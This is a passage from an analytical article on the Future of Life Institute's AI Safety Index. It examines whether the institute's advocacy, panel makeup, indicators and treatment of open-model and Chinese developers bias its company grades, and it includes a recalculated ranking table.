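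The policies are also uneven in content. For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute scored them on 29 points, using survey answers where companies had not published the text. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation they forbid. Every company got zero for checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation and for measuring whether its reporting system works. The institute gives zero when it finds no information, so some companies may do these things privately. Still, a lawyer could draft the list of prohibitions in an afternoon, while the checks and measurements would take continuing work.

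IEEE Spectrum reported in December 2024 that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, hoped executives would treat the Index as universities treat the U.S. News rankings. He reasoned that they might not enjoy being graded but would feel driven to do better the next year.

Universities have responded to those rankings, though not always as a reformer would want. Northeastern University in Boston rose from 162nd place to 98th in the decade after Richard Freeland became its president in 1996. Freeland told Boston Magazine for a 2014 article that U.S. News gave credit for classes with fewer than 20 students, so the university lowered the limit on many of them to 19. Some students did get slightly smaller classes, but a class of 19 is hardly different from a class of 20, and U.S. News still counted the change as an improvement in teaching. An AI company can raise its score with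 even less effort, by adding a sentence to its framework.

### Fines for broken promises

California has made it riskier for developers to publish such sentences. SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to implement their frameworks as well as publish them, according to the AGORA database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The fine for breaking a framework depends on how severe the violation is, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, under the provision reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

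A company that copied its rivals' best provisions to reach 51% would therefore risk a fine whenever it ignored one of them. The largest developers could easily afford the maximum fine of a million dollars per violation, but a public lawsuit would also embarrass them.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. The penalty depends on what a company has written, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it had broken a promise to act "as appropriate". Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues graded the RSP instead because they considered it more comprehensive. Anthropic may have had ordinary legal reasons for writing a narrower document, and this is only one company. But if others do the same, graders could be scoring more generous promises than the ones California enforces.

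## The objection that the raters' own causes shape the grades

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies and also campaigns for laws that would bind them and for a ban on the kind of AI that several of them are trying to build. Its grades may therefore partly measure how far a company agrees with it. If a company tests its models carefully but opposes new legislation and finds talk of human extinction far-fetched, a grader who shares the institute's views could mistake those opinions for carelessness.

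Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raised this concern about the July 2026 grades, noting that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its worries.

The institute openly advocates AI safety rules, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for them at state and federal level. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the institute's head, Max Tegmark, wants "an FDA for AI". Companies, like drug makers, would have to convince experts that a product was safe before selling it. SaferAI has a conflict of its own, having helped G42, but the objection is weaker against it because it scores only the text of a framework, so a company's politics hardly affect the score.

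### Marks for agreeing with the institute

The suspicion is easiest to justify in the information sharing domain, which counts for a sixth of the overall score. One of its ten indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In the Index, the Future of Life Institute calls the statement its own, and Kulp reported that the institute had recruited signatories as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

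The institute is therefore grading companies on whether they signed its petition. It argues that signing is a public commitment to restraint, which may be true, but a company can share a lot of information without wanting a ban.

Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey. This is easier to defend, because the institute publishes the answers in full.

Lobbying also affects the grades. The grading sheet reserves an A for companies that, among other things, advocate "publicly and legislatively" for stronger safety standards, and associates neutral positions with a C. A company that disclosed everything but thought a particular bill was badly drafted would fall short of the top grade. The evidence files list each company's position on individual bills and items such as Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group that supports AI guardrails.

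A company's position on a bill can be hard to determine. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but the file they worked from listed OpenAI as having no public stance on it. The file also quoted a letter in which OpenAI urged the state's governor to align with federal rules instead of adding requirements, and the reviewers may have read this as opposition.

The existential safety domain depends even more on the institute's worldview. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover existential safety, and says it included the domain because prominent researchers consider it urgent. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". Mistral received an F, and the institute criticizes the company's leaders in its recommendations for downplaying the danger. If Mensch is right about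 the risk, the panel marked his company down partly for a correct opinion.

Yet agreeing with the institute did little for a company's grades. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only leader of a graded company to sign the superintelligence statement, and Z.ai also answered the survey. It still got an F for existential safety and a D for information sharing, the same information-sharing grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that Elon Musk supported the institute in its early years. He told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", but his company, xAI, got a failing grade overall.

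Disagreeing with the institute did not lower grades much either. The institute describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile than Anthropic to safety regulation, but both received a B- for information sharing. The reviewers seem to have cared more about disclosure. Anthropic, which got a B+, was the only company to publish both a specification of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives them.

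### The panel and its confidential grades

The Future of Life Institute can answer that outsiders do the grading. It says it chose the seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. According to its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), it looked mainly to academia for its first panel, to avoid ties to industry. Reviewers grade against fixed descriptions of each letter grade, and the institute publishes the evidence they use, so a company can point out a mistake.

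These precautions guard better against financial conflicts than against strong convictions. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. When the first Index came out, he called it horrifying that companies whose leaders predict such an outcome had no strategy to avert it. Both sat on that first panel with Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj, and the four still hold a majority of the seats.

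Russell's standards are particularly demanding. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the December edition, quotes him asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He took that figure from the requirements for nuclear reactors. No AI company is close to offering such proof, so a reviewer who applied this standard strictly would fail all of them on existential safety.

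The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". But experts without opinions on these questions would be hard to find, and a panel that thought catastrophic risk fanciful would have its own bias. The other three reviewers are harder to describe as campaigners. Robert Trager directs an AI governance centre at Oxford and advises both governments and industry leaders, Sharon Li researches machine learning, and Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

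The institute's staff also influence the grades, since they choose the indicators and assemble the evidence. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the July edition, called corporate self-governance "just in itself inadequate" in an interview for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). She may have reached that conclusion because of the evidence. The institute says it searched for material on every company in the same way, and readers can check what it found in the published files, though omissions are harder to notice.

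Outsiders can't check the reviewers in the same way, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality probably helps reviewers be frank about companies they may have to deal with, but it prevents outsiders from comparing Revanur's grades with Li's or seeing whether the campaigners were harder on companies that lobby against regulation. A single severe grader could also lower a domain's average substantially without readers knowing.

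### The ranking without the contested domains

One rough test is to remove the two domains where the institute's causes matter most. The table's last two columns are averages calculated from the July 2026 letter grades, not figures from the institute. They tend to be lower than the published scores because the institute rounds down when converting scores to letters.

| Company | Published score | Average of all six letter grades | Without existential safety and information sharing |
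|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The top four companies stay in the same order. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud change places because of the rounding, since they also do so with all six domains included. Mistral comes last with or without the domain that penalises its scepticism, because it also received an F in the other four.

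The institute's priorities have a clearer effect on how harsh the grades look. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety. Without that domain, Anthropic's published score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI would move from a C to a C+. The institute stressed that no company had scored above a C+ overall, a result that depends on its decision to give existential safety a sixth of the score.

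The middle of the ranking was less stable in the previous edition. With the letter grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the same calculation keeps the top three in order but lifts Meta from sixth to fourth, ahead of xAI. xAI had answered the survey for that edition, and Meta had not. But only about 0.2 points separated the five lowest companies, so rounding in the letter grades could also change their order.

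The calculation also cannot detect bias within the four remaining domains. A reviewer who admires Anthropic for worrying about extinction might also grade its governance generously. Safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so a company that doubts those risks has less reason to write a good one. Reviewers can choose what to emphasise. The July edition added military use of AI to the current harms domain. Anthropic and several other companies were seeking defence work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which hurt Anthropic even though it ranked first.

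### The institute's chair and Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market launch, a coalition of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Tegmark signed as founder and chair of the Future of Life Institute, which published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on the day the statement was released.

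Tegmark can consistently sign this statement and publish an Index that ranks Anthropic first. A C+ is a poor grade on an absolute scale, and the best of nine companies may still be unsafe. The July reviewers had already accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. They had also complained about the weakened pledges the statement mentions.

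The episode is mild evidence that Tegmark does not dictate the grades, since a company he condemns had come first in all four editions of the Index. But the panel finished grading months before the statement, and his opinion of Anthropic may have worsened in between. The next edition will be harder to interpret because, if Anthropic's grade falls, the company may have behaved worse or the institute's public position may have influenced the reviewers.

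The statement also criticizes Anthropic for using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. The Index probably contributes to that reputation. Krishan's article on the July edition began by saying that independent experts rated Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, although they had given it a C+ and based much of their assessment on what it had published.

### Open models and Chinese companies

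The companies have said less about the institute's motives. Kachwala collected replies from three companies to the December 2025 edition, and none accused the institute of bias. OpenAI said that it shares its safety frameworks and research to help raise industry standards, and Google DeepMind said that it would keep improving safety as its models advance. xAI sent what appeared to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies". Five other companies did not respond.

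Mistral challenged the method in July 2026, telling Axios that the Index penalises open models like its own, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which covers whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can do little to prevent this once customers have downloaded its model. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and each received a C- for current harms, where Mistral got an F. Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, which a company can do even if its models are open.

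Chinese companies have a stronger complaint, and the institute itself acknowledges much of it. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies work more through government rules and standards, including drafts not yet in effect. The institute says this makes a fair comparison difficult, and that voluntary commitments may be scarce in China partly because of what regulators there expect. One indicator is whether companies report to a scheme run by the G7, which China does not belong to.

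The grades fit this concern. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best in current harms, where much of the evidence comes from outside tests of their models. Both got an F for risk assessment, where reviewers depend heavily on what companies disclose about their own testing.

To reduce the bias, the institute briefs its reviewers on Chinese regulation. The briefing distinguishes binding laws from local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance, and explains how much each affects companies in practice. For example, a standard on the security of generative AI is officially voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether companies have complied with binding rules, so firms have little choice but to follow it. Penalties under national law include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Each domain also has its own summary of the relevant Chinese rules.

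The briefing does not always help Chinese companies. It tells reviewers that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the most extreme risks from advanced AI, and that the country has no framework for protecting whistleblowers. The panel seems to have considered this legal context, since it said that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation. But it did not count this as leadership, and it called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. A company that believes the state should set safety rules would disagree with that description.

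Some indicators are hard for Chinese companies to score well on, no matter what the reviewers know. The institute grades company leaders on how openly they discuss catastrophic risks, but its file on DeepSeek cites a report that the Chinese government told the company not to speak to the media without approval.

The scores do not show whether the briefing makes a difference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. Their scores rose to 1.12 and 1.02 that December, then fell to 0.88 and 0.47 in July 2026, although the institute had kept the briefing. The indicators, the panel and the companies' models also changed over the same period.
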